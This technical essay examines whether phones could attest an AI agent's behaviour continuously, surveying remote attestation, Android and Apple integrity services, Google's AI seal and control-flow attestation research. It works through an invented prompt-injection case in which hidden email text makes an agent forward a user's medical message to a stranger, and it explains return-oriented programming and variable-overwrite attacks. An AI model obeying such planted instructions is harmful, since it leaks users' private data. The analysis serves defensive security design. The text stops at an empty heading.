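# Continuous behavioural attestation of AI agents on phones, and what it costs the device

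## What it means to attest an agent on a phone

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party signed evidence about its own state. Phones already do this in a narrow form. Google and Apple run services that let an app's server check that it is dealing with a genuine phone and an unmodified copy of the app. Continuous behavioural attestation would extend this to an AI agent's behaviour. While the agent works, a bank or shop would receive regularly updated evidence that the agent's actions stay within what the user allowed. Some of the components exist as products and others as research prototypes, but no phone on sale in late 2026 combines them.

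An agent here means a language model together with the program that feeds it context and runs its tool calls. The model only produces text. The program turns some of that text into taps, messages and payments, then gives the model the result. A phone agent acts in the apps on somebody's phone, where the accounts are already logged in and the card details are saved.

### Phone agents in late 2026

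The clearest shipped example is screen automation in Google's Gemini app. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) describes how a user holds down the power button and asks for a ride home or a repeat of the last takeaway, and Gemini works through the app in the background. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) lists food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps for the initial preview, which was limited to the US and Korea and to Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. By August, Google was advertising an expansion to more than 40 apps alongside the new Pixel 11.

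The chosen app opens in a virtual window on the phone, and Gemini scrolls, taps and types in it while the user does something else. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, what appears in that window is processed in the cloud. Gemini takes screenshots as it works, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that these can include anything the app displays. So the phone captures the screen, a model on Google's servers picks the next step, and the phone performs it, repeating this until the task is done.

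AppFunctions, an Android feature that McCullough introduced in the same post, gives agents a tidier way to act. A developer declares the functions an app offers, and the agent calls them by name. When a user asks for pictures of a cat, for example, Gemini calls a search function in Samsung's Gallery app and shows the photos without opening the gallery. The function runs on the phone. When Android 17 came out in June 2026, Gemini's integration with AppFunctions was still in private preview with trusted testers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Google Releases Android 17 For Supported Pixel Devices*.

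Whether an agent acts through function calls or taps affects how easily anyone can produce evidence of its actions later. A function call leaves a readable record, such as "send message" with a recipient and a text, while a tap leaves a pair of coordinates whose effect depends on what the screen showed at that instant.

Apple's Siri AI is a more doubtful case. It arrived with iOS 27 in September (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*) and can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email or a restaurant tip in a friend's message. Apple (2026) also promised actions across apps. But Punto Informatico's *Siri diventerà un vero agente AI con iOS 27.3*, citing reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, said that in-app actions were still missing and would come to Apple's own apps in December and to other companies' apps some releases later. Apple demonstrated Siri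 logging in to websites and changing compromised passwords, but removed the feature before release. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said agentic abilities would come once the company could guarantee security and privacy.

Gemini's screen automation captures the screen and performs the taps on the phone, but the model that chooses the actions runs in a data centre. Google explains in the privacy notice that some other Gemini tasks run entirely off the phone, using a remote browser or computer. A phone can observe and sign for what passes through it, but evidence about a model running on someone else's server would have to come from that server.

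### Remote attestation, step by step

The common vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which checks the evidence, and a relying party, which acts on the result. In one of its opening examples, a bank refuses to let its system transact with a device unless it knows the device is in a good state. In a phone payment, the phone is the attester and the bank is the relying party. The verifier could be the phone's maker, a specialist firm or the bank itself.

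RFC 9334 fixes no message format. The exchange that most protocols follow is simple, though, and Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, a literature review, reduce it to a challenge, a computed response and a check. Spelled out for a phone, it goes like this:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number *n*, a nonce, and sends it to the phone.
2. A protected component on the phone computes a measurement *m*: a cryptographic hash of the code or settings in question. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one bit of the input gives a different one.
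3. The same component signs *m* and *n* together, using a private key that the hardware protects. The signed bundle is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that *n* is the number it just sent, and that *m* appears in its list of reference values, the known-good measurements that the software's maker supplies.
5. The verifier reports the result, and the relying party decides what to do: accept the payment, ask the user to confirm it, or refuse.

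The signature is useful only if the key is held in protected hardware, since anyone can generate a key on a laptop and sign anything with it. So the manufacturer vouches for the key, typically with a certificate for its public half. Birkholz and colleagues call this an endorsement. The verifier trusts the phone because it trusts the manufacturer.

The nonce stops replay. Without it, malware could answer a challenge with a good response recorded before the phone was infected. A nonce alone does not prevent "time of check to time of use" attacks, in which the code that passes the check differs from the code that runs, although Banks and colleagues present nonces as the usual countermeasure. A compromised phone could keep a clean copy of the software in storage and hash that copy with the fresh nonce whenever a challenge arrived. To prevent this, the component that measures the software must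 be out of that software's reach and must read the code that is actually running. RFC 9334 therefore separates an attesting environment from a target environment and requires that the target cannot tamper with the component measuring it.

Even with isolation, the evidence may be out of date. A phone can build its evidence in layers as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel could do the same for an app. These measurements describe software at the moment it loaded. If the phone takes them in the morning and signs them at noon with a nonce issued at noon, the nonce shows when they were signed but not when they were taken. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh. They also acknowledge that the attester's state can change immediately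 after it produces the evidence, so a verifier can only decide how old it will allow the evidence to be.

The result can reach the bank by two routes. In RFC 9334's passport model, the phone sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the bank and to anyone else who asks. In the background-check model, the phone gives the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it. The passport model uses fewer resources because the phone can reuse the result, but a result issued before a purchase began doesn't cover what happened during it.

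### The protected parts of a phone

The component that measures and signs can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor or memory that hardware isolates from the main operating system. A TEE is meant to keep keys secret and code intact even when malware has taken over the rest of the phone.

On most Android phones, the TEE relies on Arm TrustZone, which gives the processor two states, a "normal world" for Android and its apps and a "secure world" for a small set of trusted programs. The hardware prevents the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. Phone makers typically use the secure world to guard cryptographic keys and match fingerprints, and ordinary app developers cannot install code there.

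Apple's Secure Enclave is a small, separate processor on the same chip as the iPhone's main processor, with its own startup code, operating system and encrypted memory. An app can ask the Enclave to create a private key and sign data with it, but the key never leaves the Enclave. Only Apple supplies the software that runs inside.

A protected virtual machine is Android's roomier option. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a real one, and the host system can normally read all of its memory. On phones that support protected virtual machines, a small layer of software beneath Android, the hypervisor pKVM, prevents Android, the host, from doing so. This lets a fairly large program run privately on the main processor. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* lists the technology among those Google uses to guard the personal data behind proactive suggestions.

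An agent's taps and messages happen in ordinary apps, so putting a signing key in any of these places does not make the agent's actions visible there. Evidence of those actions requires a trustworthy observer, meaning a component that records what the agent does.

### One train ticket, bought twice

Suppose a user asks her phone agent to buy a train ticket for Friday with her saved card and to spend less than 40 pounds. The time she has to arrive is in an email, so the agent opens her inbox.

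In the honest run the agent finds the time, opens the rail app, picks a ticket for 34 pounds, pays and stops.

In the hijacked run, one of the emails also contains a line of white text on a white background, which the user cannot see but the model reads. The line is an instruction to forward the latest message from her doctor to an unfamiliar number. The agent buys the same ticket for 34 pounds and also forwards the message.

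In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the user's request and the content reach the model as one body of text, and current models do not reliably keep the two apart. Google's help page for screen automation, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that planted text could make an agent place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages.

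The example is invented, but it is only slightly ahead of current products. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes a task in which Gemini finds a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the books in a shopping cart. The main difference is the payment. Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, card details and the final transaction, and it aims to ask before it sends a message. Google warns on the same help page that these safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks, and that the most important protection is for the user to watch the task. If she watches every step and presses the pay button herself, the bank can rely on her, but it can't if the agent pays while she is in a meeting.

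The bank cannot distinguish the two runs from their attestation results. Both runs happen on the same phone, with the same version of Android, the same agent program and the same model. Every measurement of that software matches its reference value and every signature verifies, so the verifier returns the same favourable result both times. The bank's own records don't distinguish the runs either, since they show one payment of 34 pounds to a rail company in each case.

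*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, mainly because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. But in the ticket example, even a perfectly repeatable agent would behave well with one inbox and badly with the other, because the inboxes differ. The paper's other observation, that an attacker can inject instructions and abuse an agent's tools without changing the underlying model, fits this example better.

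The bank has reason to care if an agent forwards a message on a stranger's instructions, even when nobody loses money. The agent may also obey a stranger in the next app, and it can pay with the customer's card. If the bank could distinguish this run from one in which the agent obeyed only the customer, it might hold the payment and call the customer.

### What, how often, at what cost, and to whom

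"Continuous behavioural attestation", with its price attached, bundles together four questions that the ticket helps to separate.

The evidence could cover the phone and the app, the path the agent's program took through its own code, the identity of the model, the actions the agent performed, or the fact that a safety monitor checked those actions. The bank can tell the two runs apart only if what the phone signs differs between them, and a hash of the software is the same in both.

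The timing of the evidence also matters. Evidence from the moment the user made her request is clean in both runs, because the agent has not yet opened the email. If the next evidence comes an hour later, the doctor's message will already have left the phone. The exposure window is the longest time a violation can last before the evidence shows it, and shortening it requires producing evidence more often. Dating the evidence takes care, because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own, as Birkholz and colleagues note.

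In each round, the phone also uses processor time and battery to record, hash and sign evidence and send it over a network. Birkholz and colleagues recommend allowing devices to cache and reuse evidence when computing it takes a large share of their energy budget. That suits a sensor whose software changes twice a year, but an agent can go wrong between one email and the next, so reused evidence may predate the problem.

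The last question is who gets to see the record of what the agent did. The most direct way to show the bank that the hijacked run went wrong is to send it the list of actions, but that list would include a message from the user's doctor. The honest run has the same problem. To show that nothing improper happened, the phone would have to report what the agent opened and whom it contacted, and a bank processing a payment of 34 pounds should not learn most of that.

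## What phones can already attest about device and app

A bank can already get evidence from a customer's phone through Android Key Attestation or Google's Play Integrity on Android, and through App Attest on Apple devices. This evidence describes a key, a phone or an app, and has no field for what an agent did.

### Android Key Attestation

An app asks the phone to create a key pair, and the phone's secure hardware issues a certificate for the public half. The certificate includes a block of data called the attestation extension, which describes both the key and the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines several dozen fields for it. These matter most to a bank:

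- **Challenge.** This is the nonce that the bank supplied for the new key.
- **Security level.** "TrustedEnvironment" means that the key sits in the phone's TEE. "StrongBox" means a secure element built to resist physical tampering as well. "Software" means that only Android itself protects the key.
- **Boot state.** "Verified" means that an unbroken chain of checks runs from a certificate the manufacturer put in the phone's read-only memory to the bootloader and the operating system. "SelfSigned" means that the chain starts from a key the phone's owner installed. "Unverified" means that the bootloader is unlocked, so anyone with the phone in hand could have changed the software.
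- **Patch levels.** These are the dates of the security updates for Android, for the phone maker's own code and for the kernel.
- **App identity.** This consists of the package name, the version number and a hash of the certificate with which the developer signed the app.

The secure hardware obtains the boot state without relying on Android. It depends on Android for the app's identity, which is why the Android Open Source Project calls that field the platform's "belief". A server should therefore read the boot state first, because the app's name can't be trusted if somebody has replaced the operating system.

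The app field also identifies a developer and does not measure code. Two versions of an agent from the same company have the same certificate hash, and only the version number distinguishes them. If the app downloads a new language model after installation, nothing in the certificate changes.

Suppose the bank from the ticket example wants an attestation from the agent's app before it accepts payments from it. With the server-side checks in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the exchange would run like this:

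1. The bank's server sends the app a random challenge.
2. The app asks Android's key store for a new key pair and passes the challenge along.
3. KeyMint, the key-management program in the secure hardware, creates the pair. It writes the certificate, including the challenge and the description of the phone, and signs it with an attestation key.
4. The app collects this certificate and the ones that vouch for the attestation key, up to a root certificate from Google. It sends the whole chain to the bank. Google warns developers not to check the chain on the phone itself, where a compromised Android could approve a bad one.
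5. The server checks that each certificate signs the next, that the root is one of Google's, and that none of the certificates is on Google's revocation list.
6. The server reads the attestation extension nearest to the root and ignores any others. An attacker can add a certificate with a false extension to the far end of a genuine chain.
7. The server compares the fields with what it expects: its own challenge, a hardware security level, a locked bootloader, a "Verified" boot state, a recent patch, and the agent's package name and signing certificate.

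If everything matches, the bank accepts the new public key, and the phone can then sign payment requests with the private key. The extension records the device's state when the phone generated the key, and later signatures do not update it, so a key generated in March still carries the March patch level in October. To get a newer description, the bank has to send another challenge and have the app create another key.

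Even a certificate issued a second ago describes the phone as it was when it started up. Google calls attestation a statement about "the booted state of the device". If an attacker exploits a bug in Android an hour after startup, the boot state is still correctly listed as "Verified". The patch levels help a little, because the bank can turn away phones that lack fixes for known bugs.

A certificate chain that ends in Google's root means that Google believes the hardware is secure. Google makes no claim about a chain with any other root. Phones that launched with a version of Android before 7.0 usually sign attestations with a key that anyone can read in Android's source code.

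A phone can still produce valid hardware evidence after its owner installs another operating system. GrapheneOS, an alternative version of Android, publishes its boot keys so that servers can accept "SelfSigned" phones that run it. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* calls key attestation better than Play Integrity. That position is one side of a wider dispute over who decides which phones count as trustworthy.

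### Play Integrity

With Play Integrity, a developer can leave most of this checking to Google. The app requests a verdict, Google's servers evaluate signals from the phone, and the app's server reads the result. In RFC 9334's terms, Google is the verifier and the app's developer is the relying party.

The standard verdict covers the app, the account and the device. As Google's *Integrity verdicts* explains, the app part shows whether the package and its certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. The account part shows whether the user installed or updated the app from Google Play. The device part consists of labels, and a phone receives every label whose conditions it meets:

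- **Basic integrity** requires, on Android 13 and later, only an attestation that leads back to Google's root. The bootloader may be unlocked.
- **Device integrity** means a genuine, certified Android phone. On Android 13 and later, Google requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the phone loaded a certified manufacturer's system.
- **Strong integrity** adds, on Android 13 and later, a security update within the last year for every part of the system.

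The hardware requirement and the one-year rule date from May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that the one-year rule would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. A bank that requires a strong verdict therefore turns away many honest customers with old phones.

App access risk, an optional part of the verdict, is the most relevant to agents. It shows whether other apps are running with permissions that would let them view the screen, draw over the app or control its inputs, so it could reveal an agent that uses them. But it doesn't show how apps use these permissions, so an agent that only fills in a ticket form gets the same entry as one that empties an account. Google also excludes verified accessibility services from this verdict, because people with disabilities depend on software that reads and controls the screen.

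The app can tie a verdict to one request. It computes a hash of the relevant details, such as the payee and the amount, and passes it to Play Integrity, which returns the hash inside the verdict. The server recomputes the hash from the payment it received. If someone changed 34 pounds to 340 on the way, the hashes differ. The verdict also carries a timestamp, and the server decides how old a verdict it will accept.

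### App Attest

On an iPhone, the app creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave and asks Apple to certify it, a step Apple calls attestation. The app can then sign individual requests with the key, and Apple calls these signatures assertions.

For the attestation, the server issues a one-time challenge. The app gets back a certificate chain and a block of authenticator data. That block holds a hash of the app's identifier, a hash of the public key, a marker that separates development versions from released ones, and a counter that starts at zero. Following Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server computes

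nonce = SHA-256( authenticator data ‖ SHA-256( challenge ) )

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The result must equal a value inside the certificate. If it does, and the chain leads to Apple's root certificate, the attestation belongs to this challenge and nobody has altered the authenticator data. Two further fields give the app's version and how it reached the phone, for example through the App Store or as a developer's test build.

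None of the fields that Apple tells servers to check on an iPhone contains a patch level or a boot state. The bank learns less about the phone than it would from an Android certificate and has to rely on Apple's decision to certify the key.

An assertion works in much the same way, except that the app packages its request with a new challenge instead of using the challenge alone. App Attest signs a hash of this package and the authenticator data. The counter goes up with each signature, and the server rejects any assertion whose number is not higher than the last one it received. This prevents replay because a recorded assertion carries an old number. Apple requires only that the number rise, but a server could also check for gaps. If it receives number 7 and then number 10, the app has signed two assertions that never arrived, perhaps only because the network dropped them.

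Apple says each valid assertion "reestablishes the legitimacy of the client", but the assertion proves only that the certified key signed the request. Apple's servers do not examine the phone again, and App Attest does not check the request's content. If an agent's app put a list of its own actions into the request, App Attest would sign the list whether or not it was complete.

iOS 27 adds a service called Trust Insights that does deal with behaviour, though it is the user's. It gives an app an evaluation of whether the user is likely being coached, as happens in some payment scams. On Apple's developer forum, *App Attest & DeviceCheck*, a developer who signs as S. Beck reported getting the service to run on a phone. Beck could not find the keys or the data format that a server would need to verify the signed result. Until Apple publishes them, Beck recommends using the result only to add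 warnings or extra steps, since anyone who can modify the app can also modify a decision made inside it.

### Delays, quotas and caching

Google and Apple each offer a quick check for frequent use and a slower one for occasional use. The Play Integrity figures below come from Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. The Apple delays are only a rough guide, because they are one developer's measurements, from the Apple forum thread *High Latency with `DCAppAttestService.attestKey(_:clientDataHash:)` (4–8s)*. The Apple limits come from a reply, apparently from an Apple engineer, in another forum thread, *App Attest*.

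| Check | Typical delay | Where the work happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity, standard request | A few hundred milliseconds, after a warm-up of a few seconds | Phone and Google's servers | 10,000 requests a day per app by default, for both types together |
| Play Integrity, classic request | A few seconds | Phone and Google's servers, with a fresh assessment | Shares the limit above |
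| App Attest, attestation | 4 to 8 seconds | Apple's servers | Apple recommends fewer than 100 a second |
| App Attest, assertion | About 80 milliseconds | Phone only | None |

All of an app's users share Google's default daily quota. If an agent requested a verdict every minute during a ten-minute task, 1,000 such tasks would use up the quota. Developers can request a higher one, and a bank presumably would, but Google set the default with occasional checks in mind.

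Google recommends classic requests only as a one-off check on highly valuable or sensitive actions, since they use more data and battery than standard ones. Its overview gives no figure for either. Google also advises developers to make a new standard request rather than store a verdict and reuse it, because an attacker could take a verdict from a good phone and present it from somewhere else. However, standard requests are fast partly because they use data cached on the phone, so some of the information behind a new verdict may be older than the verdict.

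An app should request an App Attest attestation once per installation and rely on assertions afterwards, according to a reply in the forum thread *App Attest Suddenly Failing in Production*. A popular app can still strain the service on the day it adopts App Attest. Another thread, *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, suggests staggering the launch and warns that Apple may ask a developer to slow down even when no call has failed.

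In the thread about failures in production, a developer whose login process depended on attestation saw two options when an outage kept evidence from arriving: show users an error message, or let them sign in insecurely. The person who replied called this a business decision. A bank that required evidence throughout an agent's task would face the same decision if the evidence stopped arriving halfway through a purchase.

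### Leaked keys and borrowed phones

Compromised devices have sometimes passed these checks. Google responds mainly by revoking attestation certificates. It publishes a list of certificates that servers should no longer accept, with reasons such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. It typically revokes a leaked key's certificate within several days.

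Revocation takes longer when it would affect many phones, or when Google can securely give those phones new keys first. Manufacturers of older phones installed attestation keys at the factory, and a whole batch could share one key. Revoking a shared key makes every phone in the batch fail the check, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

Remote key provisioning, introduced in Android 12, reduces this problem. The phone obtains its attestation certificates over the network after it has left the factory, and Google can revoke a single device's certificates. According to the Android Open Source Project, each app gets its own certificate, which expires sooner than the factory ones. For Android 15, the method is mandatory in one set of Google's documentation and optional in another, but phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Google also scheduled a new root certificate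 to fully replace the old one on phones with remote provisioning by April 2026. Older phones with factory keys continue to use the old root, so servers have to accept both.

Revoking keys does not help when the phone is genuine and its owner, or somebody in control of it, uses it to supply valid evidence to other machines. Google and Apple look for this by counting:

- Remote provisioning certificates include the approximate number of certificates that the phone received in the last 30 days.
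- Play Integrity can report how many verdicts an app requested on a phone in the last hour.
- Apple offers a fraud metric, which Apple's *Protege tus apps con App Attest*, a session from its June 2026 developer conference, describes as an approximate 30-day count of the different keys attested on a device.

An honest agent that produced evidence continuously could trip one of these alarms. Google puts a phone in the highest activity level when an app makes more than 50 standard requests in an hour, and an agent that made one request a minute would make 60. Apple's metric would not rise in the same way, because it counts keys, and an app can sign any number of assertions with one key.

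### The same evidence for both tickets

In the train ticket example, suppose the bank requests every available attestation at the moment of payment. On an Android phone, both the honest run and the hijacked run produce a "Verified" boot state, a locked bootloader, a recent patch level and an app that Google Play recognises. The request hash matches a payment of 34 pounds to the rail company. On an iPhone, the app's identifier matches and the counter has increased in both runs. The bytes differ because each exchange uses a new challenge, but every claim is the same.

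Every claim is also true. More secure hardware or faster revocation would make the evidence harder to forge, but nobody forged anything here.

The services also describe only the app that calls them. When the agent taps through the rail app, the rail company's server can request a verdict about that app, and the verdict will be good. The agent appears in it at most as another app with permission to control the screen. The bank receives no evidence about the mail app, where the attack began, or the messaging app, where the doctor's message left the phone, because neither is involved in the payment.

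### Google's AI seal

On 7 October 2026, Google announced on-device AI seal, an attempt to move an assistant's private data, and eventually the assistant itself, out of Android's reach. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a secure vault inside a protected virtual machine. It uses the pKVM hypervisor and the Android Virtualization Framework, Android's system for running virtual machines. It is meant to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over Android completely.

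Several services share one vault, partly to save memory and battery. Ang and Jiang list three kinds, which are at different stages:

- **Databases** hold and index personal information in encrypted storage. AI seal currently uses AppSearch, Android's on-device search library, for this, and phone makers can substitute their own database.
- **Inference**, meaning the running of a language model on the phone, depends on "future integrations with AICore", Android's service for on-device models.
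- **Agents** would combine the private data with the local model to carry out tasks.

An agent that reads and reasons entirely inside the vault needs a model there too, so the full design presumably has to wait for the AICore integration. The vault would not cover Gemini's cloud-based screen automation as it works today.

Ang and Jiang describe an assistant that summarises the user's schedule. It queries the database and runs the model inside the vault, and outbound controls are meant to let only the intended final answer out to Android. Malware on the phone could then see the summary but not the emails and calendar entries behind it.

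This protects the user from a compromised phone. A bank would also need evidence of which agent and which model are running inside the vault. The phone would have to measure the contents of the virtual machine and sign the result with a key that Android cannot use, and Google or the phone maker would have to publish the reference values. Some cloud enclaves already give outsiders this kind of evidence about servers. Android's ordinary key attestation cannot provide it, because its fields cover a key, the boot state and an app, but not the programs inside a protected virtual machine. It is unclear whether banks or other outside parties will be able to get such evidence from AI seal.

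The iPhone's closest counterpart is the Secure Enclave, though it is only slightly similar. It protects the key that signs an app's assertions, but it runs only software supplied by Apple, so a developer cannot move an agent into it.

A finished AI seal with outside attestation would still have trouble with the hijacked ticket. The email with the hidden instruction is part of the user's personal data, so it would enter the vault by the proper route, and the agent would read it there. The outbound controls could stop the doctor's message from going to an unfamiliar number if they checked each message against the user's request, but not if they only checked that the output came from the approved agent.

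## Attesting the path a program takes through its code

An attacker can misuse a program without changing its code, so the hash of the code stays correct, as does any attestation that relies on it. Control-flow attestation adds evidence of the path the processor took through the code while the program ran. It is good at detecting hijacked programs but mostly misses hijacked agents, because a hijacked agent's program still runs as its developer wrote it.

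### How a correct program goes wrong

A running program keeps return addresses in memory alongside its other data. A return address tells the processor where to continue when a function ends. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and copies in whatever arrives without checking the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which can include a return address. An attacker who supplies the name can then choose where the processor jumps when the function ends.

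Most modern systems don't run code from memory that a program can write to, so the attacker can't simply put new code there and run it. In return-oriented programming, the attacker instead reuses short snippets of the program's own code that end in a return instruction. By supplying a series of false return addresses, the attacker makes the processor run these snippets in an order that no developer intended. The code has not changed, so its measurement still matches the reference value.

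An attacker can also leave the return addresses alone and overwrite a value that the program tests. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that runs a privileged function only if a variable shows that the user has logged in. If the attacker flips that variable, the program runs the function for a user who has not logged in, although every jump it makes is one its developer provided for.

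Some processors and compilers already offer control-flow integrity, which blocks jumps that the developer did not provide for. *HPCCFA* (2026) explains that control-flow attestation lets somebody verify afterwards that the program followed the expected path, without blocking anything. This helps with the flipped login variable, which breaks no rule about jumps but sends the program down a different path.

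### C-FLAT, step by step

C-FLAT, the system that Abera and colleagues built, treats a program as a graph. Each node is a basic block, meaning a run of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end. Each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. Attestation then works like this:

1. The verifier analyses the program in advance, computes a hash for every valid path through the graph, and stores these values in a database.
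2. A tool rewrites the program so that every branch, function call and return first passes through a short piece of tracing code. Programmers call this instrumentation.
3. The verifier sends the device a nonce and names the part of the program that it wants attested.
4. The program runs. At each jump, the tracing code reports the source and the destination to a measurement engine in TrustZone's secure world, and the engine updates a running hash.
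5. The engine signs the final hash together with the nonce, and the verifier looks the hash up in its database.

The running hash follows a simple rule:

H_i = Hash(H_{i−1}, N_i), with H_0 = 0

Here N_i identifies the i-th block on the path. Each value depends on the one before it, so the last value is a fingerprint of the whole path. Its size is the same however long the path is.

C-FLAT relies on ordinary attestation to verify the program's code, including the tracing code. If an attacker could remove the tracing, the engine would have nothing to hash.

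### Five blocks by hand

C-FLAT uses BLAKE2, a cryptographic hash function that is far too laborious to compute on paper. A toy function is enough to show the idea: let Hash(h, n) be the remainder when 7h + n is divided by 101. Suppose a rail app's payment code has five blocks:

- **Block 1** reads the price and the payee, then tests whether the price is above 40 pounds.
- **Block 2** asks for a PIN if it is.
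- **Block 3** skips the PIN if it isn't.
- **Block 4** sends the payment.
- **Block 5** shows a receipt.

For an expensive ticket, the path is 1, 2, 4, 5. The running hash starts at 7 × 0 + 1 = 1, then becomes 7 × 1 + 2 = 9 and 7 × 9 + 4 = 67. The last step gives 7 × 67 + 5 = 474, which leaves a remainder of 70. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Path | Running hash | Final value |
|---|---|---|
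| 1, 2, 4, 5 (with PIN) | 1, 9, 67, 70 | 70 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 (without PIN) | 1, 10, 74, 18 | 18 |
| 1, 4, 5 (attacker jumps over the check) | 1, 11, 82 | 82 |

The verifier's database contains 70 and 18. If an attacker corrupts a return address and jumps from block 1 straight to block 4, the final value is 82, and the verifier rejects it.

If the attacker overwrites the result of the price test, a payment of 340 pounds goes through without a PIN. The final value is 18, which is in the database, so the verifier can detect the attack only if it also has the amount and calculates that this payment should have produced 70.

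Finally, suppose the attacker overwrites the payee on a ticket for 34 pounds. The money goes to the wrong account, but the path is still 1, 3, 4, 5 and the value is still 18, as they should be for a cheap ticket, so the change can't be detected from the path.

Loops need separate treatment because each repeat changes the hash. If the user mistypes the PIN once, block 2 runs again and the path 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 gives 87. A program with several loops would have far too many valid values to store. C-FLAT therefore hashes each repeat separately, starting from zero, and counts how often each result occurs. When the loop ends, the main hash resumes from its value before the loop. In the example, a repeat of block 2 hashes to 7 × 0 + 2 = 2. The report contains the main value 70 and the note "2, once" for one mistake, or "2, ten times" for ten.

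C-FLAT also matches each function call with its return. Otherwise an attacker could make the program enter a shared function from one place and return to another, using only edges in the graph.

### The syringe pump

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the control program of an open-source syringe pump, which they ported to a Raspberry Pi 2, a small Arm computer. The program ran without an operating system and had 13,000 instructions, 332 edges and 20 loops.

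Attestation added 1.2 seconds of work to a dose of 0.5 millilitres and 4.8 seconds to a dose of 2 millilitres. At typical flow rates, the pump takes an hour to deliver either dose, so the overhead was between 0.03% and 0.13%. These percentages are low because the pump delivers slowly. The extra time grows in proportion to the number of jumps, and a phone app that computes continuously has no idle time to absorb it.

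C-FLAT detected all three attacks that Abera and colleagues wrote for the pump. In one, they corrupted the variable that sets the dose. Every jump was still valid, but the program runs one of its loops more often for a larger dose, so the loop count in the report revealed the attack. The method worked here because the dose happened to affect a loop count, unlike the payee in the rail app.

### Larger programs

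A database of complete paths soon becomes impossible, because twenty two-way choices in a row give more than a million paths. *ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2018) cuts each path into segments at checkpoints such as system calls and loop conditions, and the verifier stores valid hashes for the segments only. With a checkpoint after each of those twenty choices, the verifier would need only 40 hashes. The device can also send reports while the program is running, so the verifier may spot an attack before it ends.

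If the verifier checked each segment only on its own, an attacker could string valid segments together in a false order. To prevent this, Toffalini and colleagues have the verifier check that each segment starts where the previous one stopped. The verifier also keeps its own list of function calls that have not yet returned, called a shadow stack, and checks every return against it.

*ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) works without the database. The device sends a compressed log of its calls, returns and indirect jumps, and the verifier replays the log against rules derived from the program's graph. To shrink the log, ReCFA leaves out calls that the verifier can infer, keeps one copy of each repeated path in a loop, and compresses what is left. This removes 93.2% of the recorded events. Most recent schemes also send a log, because recovering the path from a single hash becomes infeasible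 as the number of jumps grows (*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, 2026).

Both designs still need a good map of the program, and large programs are hard to map. Chilese, Mitev and colleagues (2024), in *One for All and All for One*, cite a finding that earlier mapping methods missed 34.9% of basic blocks on average. Their own system, RAGE, learns what normal execution looks like from one recorded run. It turns the run into a graph and trains a small neural network (8,128 parameters) to describe each block by a short list of numbers. The verifier then compares the description of a later run with that of the recorded run and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Ten more normal runs are enough to set the threshold.

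The three designs' test results are hard to compare because each team measured something different. SPEC CPU is a standard set of demanding programs, such as compilers and video encoders, and Embench is a set of small programs for embedded devices.

| Design | Test machine | Programs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaRR, by Toffalini and colleagues | Linux computer with an Intel i7 | SPEC CPU 2017 | Device produces 250,000 to over 400,000 segment hashes a second; verifier checks 2 million a second on average |
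| ReCFA, by Zhang and colleagues | Cloud server with an Intel Xeon | C programs from SPEC CPU 2006 | Running time rises by 42.3% on average, and by 0 to 360% for individual programs |
| RAGE, by Chilese and colleagues | Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX, a small Arm computer | Embench | False alarms in 3.19% of normal runs; cost of tracing on the device left out of scope |

ReCFA's figures are the best guide to the burden on a general-purpose device. Even after compression, the programs produced an average of 283 kilobytes of evidence a second. At that rate, a ten-minute task would produce about 170 megabytes.

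RAGE's false alarms would also add up. If a bank checked an agent ten times during a task, and the alarms were independent, about 28% of honest tasks would set off at least one. RAGE does well at detecting attacks that overwrite data, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 91% on Embench. But Chilese and colleagues generated those attacks by inserting about 2,000 extra steps into a normal run, which gave RAGE a changed path to detect. The altered payee would leave the path unchanged.

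OAT, another design for small devices, partly closes this gap by checking selected critical variables along with the control flow. Chilese and colleagues list it with C-FLAT and ReCFA among the schemes that require instrumented software.

### Results closer to a phone

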